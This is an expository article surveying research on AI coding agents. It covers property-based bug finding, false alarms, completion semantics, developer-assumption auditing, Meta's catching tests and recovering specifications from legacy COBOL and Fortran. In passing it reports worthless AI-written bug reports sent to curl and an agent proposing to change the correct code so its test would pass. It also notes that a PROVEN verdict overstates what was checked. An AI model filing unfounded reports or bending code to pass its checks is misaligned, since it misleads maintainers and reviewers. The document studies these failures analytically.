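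The code-only agent saw that the button and the removal disagreed and proposed changing the removal to match the button. That would have made its test pass, but the requirements allow removal between equals, so the agent would have copied the button's mistake into the removal. The other agent checked the removal against the requirements first and correctly proposed changing the button. Similarly, if the billing system's monthly job and corporate code disagreed about when the fee starts, an agent could make them agree on the wrong day.

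#### How much the requirements contributed

The agent found 126 candidate bugs when it started from the requirements and 113 when it started from the code alone, but this difference could be due to chance. When Shukla and colleagues ran each method three times, the code-only agent found more in two of the three pairs of runs. The kinds of bugs differed more consistently. Mishandled input made up 26% to 27% of the bugs in the runs that began with the requirements, and 42% to 48% in the code-only runs.

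The two agents in the main experiment also had different prompts. In a more closely matched comparison, one agent wrote its rules from the requirements alone and couldn't revise their meaning after reading the code, while the other wrote its rules from the code alone. The first found 78 candidate bugs and the second found 117, with 37 in common. The first also wrote more tests per bug, whereas in the main experiment the agent that began with the requirements wrote fewer than half as many tests as the other. That reduction therefore probably came from instructions to concentrate on a few promising rules.

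A language model decided what counted as a bug, with no list of known bugs to check against. Two researchers examined 25 candidate bugs without knowing which method had found them and judged all 25 to be real defects, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice. All 25 applications had detailed requirements, and Shukla and colleagues expect the method to do worse when requirements are thin or outdated.

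### When the documentation states the rule

PBT-Bench shows how well agents find bugs when they don't have to guess what was intended, because each planted bug breaks a documented rule. Every bug leaves the library's existing tests passing, as the wrong day in `late_fee` would. When told to write property-based tests covering the whole documentation, the nine models that Jing and colleagues tested in the same harness found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs.

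The instructions affected Claude Opus 4.8 the most. It scored 39.3% when asked only to write a failing test, less than half its score with the fuller instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, fell only from 83.4% to 76.7%, and two of the weaker models scored higher with the vaguer request. For Opus, nearly all the gain came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover everything documented. Further advice on which kinds of properties to look for raised its score by only 0.2 points, so it could already turn a documented rule into a test.

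Shukla and colleagues found that the benchmark's documentation sometimes described the planted bugs outright, which made the task too easy, so they wrote new reference documents from the libraries' websites. With these, their two methods found 88% and 85% of the bugs, and both methods found 288 of the 342 bugs that either found. In the 25 applications, the overlap was only 70 of 169. Both agents had the documentation this time, which probably explains much of the difference, but the new documents also described individual functions in detail and the bugs were of a different kind.

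In a sample of failures from the open-ended request, 59% came from a wrong expected value. With the more specific instructions, the agents that still failed mostly had the right rule but didn't test the inputs that trigger the bug. In 31% of the sampled failures they had told Hypothesis to skip those inputs, and in another 31% they had chosen a range that didn't include them. An agent that knew the owner's rule but generated only days 31 to 365 would make the same mistake with the late fee.

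Documentation matters so much here because most of these bugs cause no obvious failure. Of the bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported to maintainers, 156 produced wrong results, which a test can detect only by comparing them with the right answer.

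## Why do agents report deliberate behaviour as a bug?

An agent can avoid copying a program's mistakes by comparing the program with its own idea of what it should do. If that idea is wrong, the agent reports deliberate behaviour as a bug. For instance, the property-based test that rejects negative late fees is wrong if the company means to pay customers whose accounts are in credit.

Maaz and colleagues sampled reports from their property-based testing agent, and 56% were valid. Two of the agent's false alarms came from rules that most programmers would have accepted.

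### An Easter that falls on a Monday

The `easter()` function in the date library python-dateutil returns the date of Easter for a given year. The agent's rule was that Easter falls on a Sunday. For some years, the function returned a date that wasn't a Sunday when the agent asked for the Julian calendar, the older calendar that Orthodox churches use to work out Easter.

dateutil's description of its Easter function lists three methods. The first does the original calculation in the Julian calendar, and the second converts the result to the Gregorian calendar. For 2024, the first method correctly gives 22 April. *The Determination of Easter* puts Orthodox Easter that year on 22 April in the Julian calendar and 5 May in the Gregorian. But the function returns an ordinary Python date, which Python treats as Gregorian, and 22 April 2024 was a Monday. The two calendars are 13 days apart from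 1900 to 2099, so the first method returns a Monday for every Easter in those years.

The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intentional, but agreed that it was confusing. The agent had evidence for both readings, because the description names the Julian calendar while the result's type implies the Gregorian one. The repeated Mondays also suggested that the behaviour was deliberate, since an arithmetic error would more likely give a different weekday from year to year.

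### A dictionary in name

The web library Requests provides an object, `codes`, for looking up the numbers that web servers send back, such as 404 for a missing page. According to the description in Requests' *status codes*, programmers can read a number as an attribute, as in `codes.teapot`, or as a dictionary item, as in `codes['temporary_redirect']`. The class of `codes`, `LookupDict`, builds on Python's dictionary type, `dict`. The agent therefore tested whether `codes` behaves like a dictionary and found that it doesn't.

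The GitHub user michal-klimek had already complained about this in 2022, showing that asking `codes` for its list of keys returns an empty list, even though looking up a status code works. After storing 700 under the key `my_code`, the user could see the key in the list but got nothing back when looking it up. The complaint disputed a maintainer's earlier comment that `LookupDict`, the class of `codes`, "absolutely includes all of the dict methods". According to Maaz and colleagues, a maintainer then replied that `LookupDict` was not meant to work like a dictionary.

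Nobody in the thread disputed the actual behaviour, so running more code would not have settled anything. Maaz and colleagues list this "intent ambiguity" as a limitation of their method, since the agent can't tell whether a departure from convention is deliberate or a mistake.

### What a piece of code can mean

For both of these reports, the agent could read all the relevant code. Often it can't, because its context window is limited and it has opened only some of the files, so it has to make assumptions about the rest. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) proposes *completion semantics*, a way to define when a conclusion drawn from part of a program is correct.

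A completion of a code fragment is any whole program that contains the fragment unchanged. Since many different programs could contain the same function, someone has to decide which ones are admissible, meaning reasonable to consider. If *M* is the set of admissible completions, then:

- a claim that something *can* happen is correct if it happens in at least one program in *M* (∃*C* ∈ *M*);
- a claim that something *always* happens is correct only if it happens in every program in *M* (∀*C* ∈ *M*).

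Both rules skip programs to which the question doesn't apply, such as ones that don't compile when the question is about running them.

Here is Liu and colleagues' first example, in C, with the names changed. A struct is a group of values stored together.

```c
int first(struct Box *box) {
    int *numbers = box->items;
    memset(box, 0, sizeof(*box));
    return numbers[0];
}
```

The function stores the location of the box's items, fills the box with zeros, and returns the first item. Whether it always returns zero depends on how another file defines `items`.

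| Definition of `items` | What the zeros overwrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `int items[3]`, an array of three numbers inside the box | The numbers | 0 |
| `int *items`, a pointer (the address of numbers stored elsewhere) | Only the address | Whatever the first number was, such as 7 |

If both definitions are possible, it is wrong to claim that the function always returns zero. An agent that opens the file with the definition can rule out one of the two, which settles whether the function always returns zero.

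A bug report is a claim that something can happen, so it is correct if the failure occurs in even one possible version of the program. This helps explain why agents report so many bugs, since the fewer constraints an agent puts on the rest of the program, the easier it is to find a version in which a function fails. For example, "the late fee can be negative" is correct if some possible caller passes in a customer who is in credit. If the monthly job skips those customers and nothing else calls `late_fee`, the report is true of the function but not of the billing system.

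### A buffer overflow that needs a broken helper

The main example in the paper is a mistaken report to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. An AI-written report to the project's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding vulnerabilities, warned of a buffer overflow. In this kind of bug, a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. The code in question turns 16 random bytes into text, using a helper function, and copies the text into a space of 40 characters called `keyval`:

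```c
if(randlen >= sizeof(keyval))
  return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;

strcpy(keyval, randstr);
```

The function `strcpy` copies text until it reaches an end marker, without checking whether the text fits, so it is a well-known source of overflows. But the two lines above the `strcpy` call already stop the surrounding function if the text is too long. A curl developer asked the reporter why that check wasn't enough and how the text could ever get longer than the space. The standard encoding turns 16 bytes into 24 characters, so the text would fit even without the check.

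The overflow can still happen if the helper is broken. Liu and colleagues describe one that returns 40 characters with no end marker and gives their length as 20, so the check passes and `strcpy` writes past the end of the buffer. This helper compiles, so the report is correct if any program that compiles is allowed, but wrong if the helper has to do what its name and results suggest, as the real one does. When asked to write a reasonable helper that would cause the overflow, GPT-5 answered that it could not see one.

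### Building the missing program

Liu and colleagues turned this into a test. When a model reports a bug in a function, an agent must write the missing code around the function, then compile and run the result. A separate check, such as a tool that detects memory errors, determines whether the bug occurs. If it does, the program is a *witness* for the report. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, had three tries per report.

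The researchers tested the method on 50 real vulnerabilities, 12 false reports from the curl project's list of worthless AI-written reports, and 30 claims, half of them false, about short programs from coding contests. They also tried two variations on the false claims. In one, the agent could use any program that compiled. In the other, they added the context that made the claim false. The table shows how many claims got a witness.

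| Claims | Any program that compiles | Plausible program | Plausible program, with added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real vulnerabilities | Not tested | 43 | Not tested |
| 15 true claims about contest programs | Not tested | 15 | Not tested |
| 12 false curl reports | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 false claims about contest programs | 9 | 7 | 0 |

A witness is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that a report is right. Even when the agent was supposed to keep to plausible programs, 11 of the 27 false claims had a witness. Seven real vulnerabilities had none, so a missing witness doesn't prove that a report is wrong.

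The zeros in the last column show that a sentence or two of added context would have prevented each false report, but not that an agent could have worked out that context. The researchers wrote it by hand to match what the curl developers, or the contest programs' own tests, assumed. The agent was also given only the function, whereas a coding agent with the whole repository could have looked further.

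Three of the four curl reports with a plausible witness show what kind of knowledge was missing:

- A short function, `storebuffer`, writes a character into a space without checking whether there is room. The witness sets aside room for one character and calls the function twice. In curl, the caller checks for room first.
- A function changes the list of cookies while going through it. The witness has two parts of the program doing this at the same time. The developers replied that curl never runs the function that way.
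- A check on how long a cookie lasts fails if the current time is too large a number. That would require a computer to store the time in an unusual format, for example with 65 bits, which the rules of the C language permit but no modern system uses.

An agent could settle the first by reading the callers. To settle the second, it would have to be sure it had found every route to the function. The third depends more on computers in general than on curl.

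Liu and colleagues argue that opening more files only moves the boundary between the code an agent has seen and the code it has to imagine. That is true, but moving the boundary can be enough, as it is for `storebuffer`. Their framework fits the dateutil and Requests cases less well, because there the agent had the code that produced the result, and the open question was whether that result should count as wrong.

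### Working out what the developer assumed

Another approach is to ask what a developer assumed when writing a function, then look for ways those assumptions could be false. Liu and Böhme (2026) did this with a method called CREED in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. CREED uses a single prompt to have the model list what a function does and infer the developer's beliefs behind each action. The model then judges whether each belief is reasonable by normal security standards and works out when it would fail.

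One of their examples is a sign-in function that returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password. The likely belief is that an attacker can't tell the two apart, which is a reasonable aim. But the function does a slow calculation on the password only if the user exists, so an attacker can find out who has an account by timing the replies. Another example is a function that cancels a payment after checking that the request and the payment belong to the same website. Here the belief is unreasonable, because belonging to the same site doesn't give one user the right to cancel another's payment.

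The researchers tested the method on 50 functions with vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A method got credit if it explained the known vulnerability correctly. The table also shows how many findings a person would have to read for each known vulnerability.

| Method, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vulnerabilities explained | Findings per vulnerability |
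|---|---|---|
| Inferring beliefs (CREED) | 39 | 7.9 |
| A general security prompt, with extended reasoning | 34 | 11.3 |
| One agent reports and three others debate and filter | 21 | 3.3 |
| Inferring beliefs, followed by the same debate | 18 | 2.8 |

Sceptical reviewers removed false alarms, but they also rejected more than half of the vulnerabilities the first agent had found. Telling an agent to doubt itself more isn't enough, because without further evidence it will doubt real bugs too.

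The second column of numbers overstates the wasted effort because some of the other findings were also real vulnerabilities. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function by hand and judged 37 of the 50 correct, of which 23 were the known vulnerability and 14 were others. Ten of the 13 false alarms had the same cause as the `storebuffer` report. The model had correctly identified when the function would fail, but a caller, or a protective function that it calls, already prevented that. In the other three, the model missed a restriction inside the function.

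All 50 functions contained a vulnerability, so the share of correct reports would probably be lower in ordinary code, where most functions have none. For six of the 39 vulnerabilities, the model also made the same report about the fixed version of the function.

The method relies on security standards to decide which beliefs are reasonable, and Liu and Böhme say that it reaches its limit where an application has its own rules. For example, it missed a vulnerability that let users share files they had no permission to download. The function checked for permission to share, and general security practice does not require permission to download as well. That requirement was the application's own policy, and the rules for a late fee are entirely policies of this kind.

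### Recording evidence for and against

An agent that reports `LookupDict` as broken usually leaves out the evidence against that conclusion. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a framework in which an agent breaks a question into smaller claims and rates the evidence for and the evidence against each claim separately, as absent, weak or strong. The agent also keeps the evidence so that a person can check it.

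The worked example is a program that receives payment requests. It uses two invented outside libraries whose source code the agent can't read, one to interpret the request and one to check its signature. The agent has to decide whether only signed and valid data can reach the payment step.

The agent first skims the documentation of the library that interprets requests, finds nothing wrong, and records weak evidence of safety. The signature library's documentation doesn't mention some of the checks the program needs. The agent records this as only weak evidence against safety, because the checks may exist but be undocumented. It then reads the payment code, which does no checks of its own, and returns to the first library with a narrower question. It finds a security notice about the exact version in use and records strong evidence against safety.

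The whole example takes 12 steps. Marks can only go up, so each claim can change at most four times, and the seven claims at most 28 times. The process therefore always ends if the number of claims is limited, but a mark also stays high after the agent discovers that it misread something. Mitchell and Wang suggest controlled ways to lower marks, and ranking evidence by how trustworthy it is, with a model's unsupported judgement at the bottom and evidence that a person or a tool has checked at the top.

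They have not built or tested the system, so no results show that it would reduce false alarms. They also acknowledge that it can't correct an agent that consistently misjudges evidence. But the two marks would be useful for `LookupDict`, because the claim that it should behave like a dictionary has strong support from the type it builds on and strong evidence against it in the maintainer's reply. An agent that saw both marks would have good reason to ask a question instead of reporting a bug.

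### Asking the author of a change

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that checks risky code changes before they go live. It generates *catching tests*, which pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Such a test shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, but engineers usually change code for that purpose, so the test doesn't show whether anything is wrong.

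The system therefore tries to infer what the engineer intended. A language model gets the code and the change's title and summary, and describes mistakes someone could make when trying to carry out that intent. It then adds each mistake to the old code and writes a test that would catch it. The system runs these tests on the engineer's actual change and keeps those that fail. Becker and colleagues point out that emails, task descriptions and discussions between engineers could also help infer intent, but their first version didn't use them.

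They generated 22,126 tests with several methods. Three of the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Tests that failed only on the new version | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for the old code without seeing the change | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Assume that the change is a bug | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Infer the intent and its risks first | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Inferring the intent nearly doubled the share of changes with a catching test. These tests are only candidates, though, and Becker and colleagues don't report how many confirmed bugs came from each method.

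They then filtered the candidates with fixed rules and language models, which cut the work for human reviewers by about 70%. Some rules use the stated purpose of a change. If an engineer says a change only reorganises code or removes unused parts, any difference in behaviour is suspicious. If the change adds a feature, a difference in existing behaviour is suspicious.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about the most promising candidates. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. So even after the filters and a human review, about four in five of the reports were false alarms.

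Becker and colleagues consider this acceptable because the false alarms are so easy to deal with. The first message describes the difference, for example that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asks whether the engineer expected that. It doesn't include a test or accuse anyone of a mistake. Engineers needed a few minutes at most to answer. They had also just written the code, which makes such questions much easier to answer than questions about a billing system that someone wrote 20 years ago. A system that nobody is changing also has no trusted earlier version to compare with.

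### Which assumptions an agent can find

The cases in this section differ in where the missing assumption was.

| Assumption | Where an agent could find it |
|---|---|
| There is room for one more character (curl) | The callers of the function |
| Only one part of the program changes the cookies at a time (curl) | All the routes to the function, or a developer |
| The Easter date is in the Julian calendar (dateutil) | The function's description |
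| A change should leave existing behaviour alone (Meta) | The title or summary of the change |
| `LookupDict` is not a full dictionary (Requests) | A discussion on GitHub |
| Sharing a file requires permission to download it | The application's policy, or its owner |
| Customers in credit should get a negative fee | The contract, or the billing manager |

Callers are the best place to start, because checking them would have prevented most of the false alarms that Liu and Böhme examined. But callers only show how people use the code now, and many of a library's callers are in other people's programs. The maintainer who defended `LookupDict` in the earlier discussion made this point when refusing to remove its dictionary features, which Requests itself didn't use. An agent that searched only the repository would have found no reason to keep them.

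Version history and discussions can record what people wanted, even when it was odd. These records can also conflict, as the two maintainers' comments on `LookupDict` seem to, so the agent has to check who wrote each comment and when. The person who summarised a change may also have misunderstood the requirement.

If none of these places has an answer, only a person can supply one, and sometimes that person has to decide for the first time. The billing manager, for example, may never have thought about customers in credit. An agent can make this easier by asking as Meta does: "A customer who is 200 in credit gets a fee of −3.00 after 30 days. Is that what you want?"

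The answer also has to be somewhere the next agent will look. Maaz and colleagues' agent had internet access when it tested `LookupDict` in 2025, three years after the GitHub discussion, and it still raised the same complaint.

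## Can documents recovered from code replace the missing ones?

If the billing manager decides what should happen to customers in credit, someone has to record the decision, but the billing system has no documentation to add it to. An agent can write some documentation from the code.

Companies mostly want documents recovered from code when they plan to move an old system to a newer language. Many such systems use COBOL, a business language from around 1960. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) reports that COBOL still runs more than 40% of online banking, that the systems' developers have often left, and that important business rules may survive only in the code.

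### From code to rules

*AgentModernize* (2026) describes a typical procedure. An agent reads the source code and configuration files and lists the business rules it finds. Some rules are explicit in a condition or a comment. The agent infers implicit ones from default values, error handling or dependencies between files. Each entry has a description, the file and lines, the inputs, the effects, and a confidence of high, medium or low.

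The entry for `late_fee` would be "charge 1.5% of the balance when payment is more than 30 days late", with high confidence. But that confidence depends on how clearly the agent could extract the rule from the code, so it would be high even if the contract set a different deadline. Implicit rules are riskier. If the billing system treats customers with no recorded region as domestic, an agent might list that as a policy even if a programmer only added it to prevent a crash.

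COBOL programs declare their data in a separate division, so part of a rule can be outside the calculation. *CoSTAR* (2026) argues that a summary of a section of code has to take those declarations into account. Suppose a COBOL version of the billing system stores the fee in an unsigned field. COBOL drops the minus sign when it stores a negative number there, so a customer who is 200 in credit would pay 3.00 instead of receiving it. A reader couldn't tell this from the line that multiplies the balance by 0.015.

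Programs can also depend on each other even if neither calls the other. One might write a nightly file of overdue customers that another reads at the end of the month. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* describes agents that follow calls and also look for these links in shared files and databases.

### Several requirements for the same four lines

Even an agent that has read everything must choose what to write. Each of these requirements fits `late_fee`:

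- "Charge 1.5% after 30 days."
- "Charge the highest legal rate, currently 1.5%, after 30 days."
- "Charge 1.5% after one billing period."

For a customer billed monthly under today's law, the three give practically the same fee. But if the legal ceiling falls to 1%, only the second lowers the fee, and if the company starts billing some customers quarterly, the third gives them about 90 days. Until a change like these, a programmer who builds a new system from the wrong one will get correct bills.

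Architecture has the same problem. The fee calculation could belong to billing or to contract management, and the code may support either description. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues write, "Code does not determine a unique architecture, specification or intent".

### Rebuilding 29 libraries from recovered documents

In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a design such documents capture.

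Their system gives the language model a compressed map of the project instead of its source code. An ordinary analysis tool makes the map, which shows the project's modules (files or groups of files that belong together) and how they depend on each other. For ANTLR, a tool for building parsers, the source takes 653,000 tokens and the map 56,000. The model also gets project files such as the README and the list of outside libraries. From these it writes a statement of what the stakeholders want, a list of requirements, and an architecture description. The researchers produced these documents for 10,764 open-source projects.

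This input leaves out a lot. For the billing system, the map would show that the monthly job depends on the file containing `late_fee`, but it wouldn't include the 30 or the 1.5%. Those numbers would appear in the documents only if they were in the README.

Three open-weight models wrote documents for a sample of 1,000 projects, and GPT-6 Luna rated the documents from 1 to 5. Some of the average ratings are below.

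| Quality | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of contradictions | 4.31 | 3.84 | 3.60 |
| Clear | 4.14 | 3.96 | 3.92 |
| Supported by the evidence | 3.02 | 2.42 | 2.11 |
| Requirements for speed, security and similar qualities | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.77 |

The documents were more readable than reliable. The grader's instructions normally capped a rating at 3 for a major defect, so the third row suggests that a typical document made at least one serious claim that the evidence didn't support. Requirements for speed and security got the lowest ratings, probably because a map of dependencies rarely shows how fast or secure a program must be. The statements of intent got the highest ratings of the three documents, but the grader compared them with what the code supports because the stakeholders' original intent was not available.

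#### What the agent rebuilt

The researchers then had an agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rebuild 29 small Python libraries. Unlike the agents in ProgramBench, it couldn't run the original. In every run it got the statement of intent, 30% of the library's tests, and a contract naming the modules, classes and functions that the tests use. The other 70% of the tests were hidden. In half the runs the agent also got the requirements and the architecture. The table averages 340 runs, using documents from Gemma and Qwen3.5.

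| Measure | Intent only | Intent, requirements and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Module precision | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Module recall | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Module F1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Length of the task text | 1,000 tokens | 4,800 tokens |

The 2.1-point difference in hidden tests could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 5.8-point gain, and results for individual libraries ranged from 21.9 points worse to 24.3 points better.

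Module F1 measures whether the new library has the same modules as the original, ignoring those the contract already names. Suppose a billing library has ten modules and the contract names four, leaving six for the agent to work out. The agent builds five modules of its own, and three of them match modules in the original.

- Precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, the share of its modules that match.
- Recall is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50, the share of the original's modules that it built.
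- F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.55.

If the architecture description leads the agent to build one more matching module, precision and recall both become 4 ÷ 6, and F1 rises to 0.67. The average gain in the experiment, 0.09, was a little smaller than this rise and was statistically significant. The structure came closer to the original in 17 of the 24 libraries where the measure applies.

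A library can match the original's modules and still behave incorrectly, for example by charging the wrong fee. Part of the gain may also come from copying names, since the architecture descriptions name modules from the original. The agent built 70% of the modules named in the descriptions when it had them and 58% when it didn't. Qwen3.5's documents named about twice as many of the projects' modules and other parts as Gemma's but didn't help significantly more, raising F1 by 0.12 compared with 0.08. Sas and colleagues therefore think the description of how the parts fit together matters more than the names. With only 24 libraries, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

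#### Why the tests hardly changed

The agent may have been too weak to benefit from better documents. It used up its limit of 1,000 steps in 69% of runs and passed only about half of the tests it could see and run. The tests and the contract also specified much of what to build, and Sas and colleagues leave open whether the documents would improve correctness for an agent that had neither.

The experiment has no runs in which the agent worked from the libraries' original documentation, so it can't show whether recovered documents are as good. It also makes recovery look better than it would be for the billing system, because the libraries have READMEs in which people explain their own projects and the billing system doesn't.

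### The old program as the specification

A team replacing an old system can learn its behaviour more exactly by running the old program than by reading any recovered document. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes such a project. It is the company's own account, and Mistral sells the coding agent it used.

The program was a 40,000-line Fortran 77 simulator of underground reservoirs, belonging to a European energy operator. The client wanted it in modern C++. The simulator had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered over old PDFs and comments. Fortran 77 limits names to six characters, lets a whole program share its variables, and silently creates a new variable when a name is misspelled.

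Before migrating anything, Mistral built a way to compare the Fortran and C++ versions. Agents added lines to the Fortran code that save the program's values at chosen moments, and a test framework loads these into the C++ version. The two versions have to agree on the final results and on intermediate values that the client's reservoir engineers had picked out as critical. In one run, the gas density `RHOG` was 42.71834, and this became the expected value for the new C++ module. The old program's output serves as a specification, so people can check that the new program agrees without knowing why the density is 42.71834.

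Over a hundred agents also documented the code. They started with the routines that call no others and worked upwards, so that an agent describing a routine could build on descriptions of the routines it calls. Each agent could look things up in the old PDFs, and another agent reviewed the results.

The comparison didn't make the migration automatic. In the first attempt, one agent translated each routine on its own over a week. The result worked but looked like Fortran in C++ syntax. In the second, agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed each module together. The code was much better, but the agents got stuck on bugs with nobody to help. In the third, a person ran the agents module by module.

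#### Equal does not mean right

Comparing the new system's outputs with the old one's preserves the old system's mistakes along with its rules, just as tests written from faulty code preserve its faults. If the late fee was meant to start on day 30 but the old system starts it on a different day, a new version that correctly starts it on day 30 would fail the comparison.

Mistral's own example shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. The Fortran routine calculates the gas density in every cell of the reservoir. It takes the density from one row of a table and adjusts it for the difference between that row's pressure and the cell's. The printed code uses the same row, `IV`, for every cell, while the C++ version looks up the row that fits the pressure it receives.

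Suppose the table has these two rows:

| Pressure | Density | Change in density per unit of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.7 |

For a cell at pressure 250, the Fortran code with `IV` set to the first row gives 80 + 0.8 × 150 = 200, while the C++ code uses the second row and gives 160 + 0.7 × 50 = 195. For a cell at pressure 150, both give 120. A comparison would find the difference only if it included the first cell, and it still wouldn't show which result is right. A team trying to match the old program would choose 200. This example is simplified, and the real simulator may not behave this way, but a reservoir engineer would have to say whether using one row was an error or a deliberate shortcut.

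Copying first and correcting later still has an advantage. If the new system starts out identical to the old one, the company can move the fee to day 30 as a separate change and see exactly which bills it affects. If the agent corrects rules during the migration, any difference between the old and new bills could be an improvement or a new bug.

#### Finding the inputs to compare

The comparison covers only the inputs that someone tries. In July, Lingamneni (2026) had agents look for better inputs in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*. The method runs a COBOL program and its Java translation side by side, with stand-ins for databases and other outside systems. An agent varies the stand-ins' data to reach more of the program's branches (the possible routes at each decision). When it can't reach any more, another step identifies the condition blocking it.

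The method reached 91.90% of the branches in a company program resembling those in real use, and nearly all the branches in two open-source programs. The longest of the three had 4,114 lines. The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test, but about 8% of the company program's branches went unchecked, and in all three programs the two versions could still differ on values that nobody tried.

Comparisons can also reveal something nobody knew about the old program. Hanawa (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, used an agent to adapt a Fortran weather simulation of more than 250,000 lines to run on graphics chips. In five of the 162 pieces of the program checked against values saved from a real typhoon simulation, the results differed because the two kinds of hardware round numbers or calculate built-in functions slightly differently. In some cases, a tiny difference pushed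 a value over a threshold, so the two versions took different branches. The old result had depended on the last digits of a calculation, a detail that a description of the code would probably have left out. Hanawa could tell the developers where this happens.

*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic plugin for Claude Code that compares the old and new versions of a program. Claude extracts rules with references to the source, and a person approves a plan before Claude writes any code. Claude then runs both versions on the same inputs and plants deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them. The verdict is PROVEN, PARTLY PROVEN or NOT PROVEN. PROVEN overstates the result, because the versions have only been shown to agree on the inputs tried. A rewrite that perfectly copied the free day 30 would be rated PROVEN, though a billing manager who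 read the extracted rules before approving the plan could keep that error out of the new code.

GitHub describes a different arrangement for COBOL. One agent extracts the business logic, a second writes tests from it, and a third writes modern code that passes them. The recovered document serves as the specification. If the first agent writes "30 or more" where the old program has "more than 30", the tests and the new code will repeat the mistake, and only running the old program would expose it.

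### What experts have checked

People who know the business would be the best check on a recovered document. The COBOL studies that brought in experienced developers had them judge other things. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), developers ranked three models' code, either newly written or translated between COBOL and Java, by correctness, readability and COBOL conventions. They weren't given recovered rules to compare with a company's real ones.

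*Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) generated COBOL programs from specifications. Three experts with 20 to 30 years of experience in old systems reviewed the specifications, which an agent had written, and two others reviewed the programs. The programs had been deliberately damaged to make them realistic, but the experts still found them too synthetic and tidy. For example, the programs always marked the end of a condition explicitly, whereas real COBOL often relies on a full stop, which is easier to get wrong. So a method that works well on generated COBOL may do worse on a bank's code.

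Of the work Sas and colleagues mention, the evaluation of CIAO, a system that writes architecture documents from source code, comes closest to a direct check. Reviewers found its documents for 22 small projects useful, and most of these reviewers were researchers who had contributed to the projects. But small research projects whose developers are still around have little in common with a billing system whose developers have all left.

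Without experts, a company could check whether several models agree. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) proposes combining measures such as agreement between models and how much of the code a summary covers. Under this proposal, summaries of COBOL code that score well would be safe to use, and the rest would go to an expert. This is a sensible way to find summaries that misdescribe the code, but it would not flag the free day 30, because every competent model would describe that correctly.

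### When the repository is not the whole system

Osmani (2026) argues in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that missing documents are only part of the difficulty with an old codebase. The repository no longer completely describes how the system behaves, because workarounds, older services and other teams' expectations exist outside it. So even a perfect account of the code would leave out part of how the system works.

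A case from Apache SkyWalking, an open-source program for monitoring other software, supports this. The project's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes a large rewrite done with agents. The project could change its internals freely, but every measurement had to keep its exact name because hundreds of users' dashboards, alerts and scripts depend on those names. A person who knew the users had to set that limit. An agent that read only the code might have changed an ugly name and broken users' dashboards.

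Osmani bases his remedies on experience and gives no measurements for them. The first is a map of the code that shows how freely an agent may work.

| Zone | What is in it | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Isolated code with good tests | Work on its own |
| Yellow | Code of mixed quality | Make changes after writing characterization tests |
| Red | Sensitive code, such as billing, payroll or permissions | Work only with a person at every step, or not at all |

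A person draws the map, and a yellow area becomes green only when the tests exist and its owner has reviewed the agent's first changes. Osmani says a model's confidence is a poor guide to how much freedom to give it, and that the possible damage and how easily people could notice and undo it matter more. This applies to `late_fee`, where an agent has good reason to be confident but a mistake would reach every customer's bill.

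Characterization tests record what old code does now. According to ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025), the usual method comes from the programmer Michael Feathers. You write a check that you know will fail, for example that the fee on day 31 is 999. The failure shows the actual value, 3.00, and you put that into the test.

Osmani's second remedy is to "write down what the code can't say, and nothing else". Agents can work out a system's structure themselves, so the notes should cover business rules, the reasons for odd decisions and outside constraints. For the billing system, a note would explain where the 1.5% comes from but not list the files that use it. Short notes are also easier to keep up to date, which matters because the agents in Xu and Wu's experiment mostly followed an outdated instruction file even when the code contradicted it. A mistake that an agent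 recorded as a rule could therefore persist after someone had corrected the code.

An agent can't write this note from the code. Osmani's third remedy partly addresses that problem. Before anyone changes yellow or red code, an agent makes a separate read-only pass and leaves a short memo on the code's callers, owners, tests, history and open questions. Each claim cites a file, an issue, an ownership record or a dashboard. *Reversa* (2026), a system that turns old software into specifications for agents, similarly marks each statement's source and certainty, and notes what is missing.

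In such a memo, the claim "no fee through day 30" would cite the second line of `late_fee`, so readers could see that only the code supports it. The memo would list "Why 1.5%?" as an open question, with the billing manager's name next to it.
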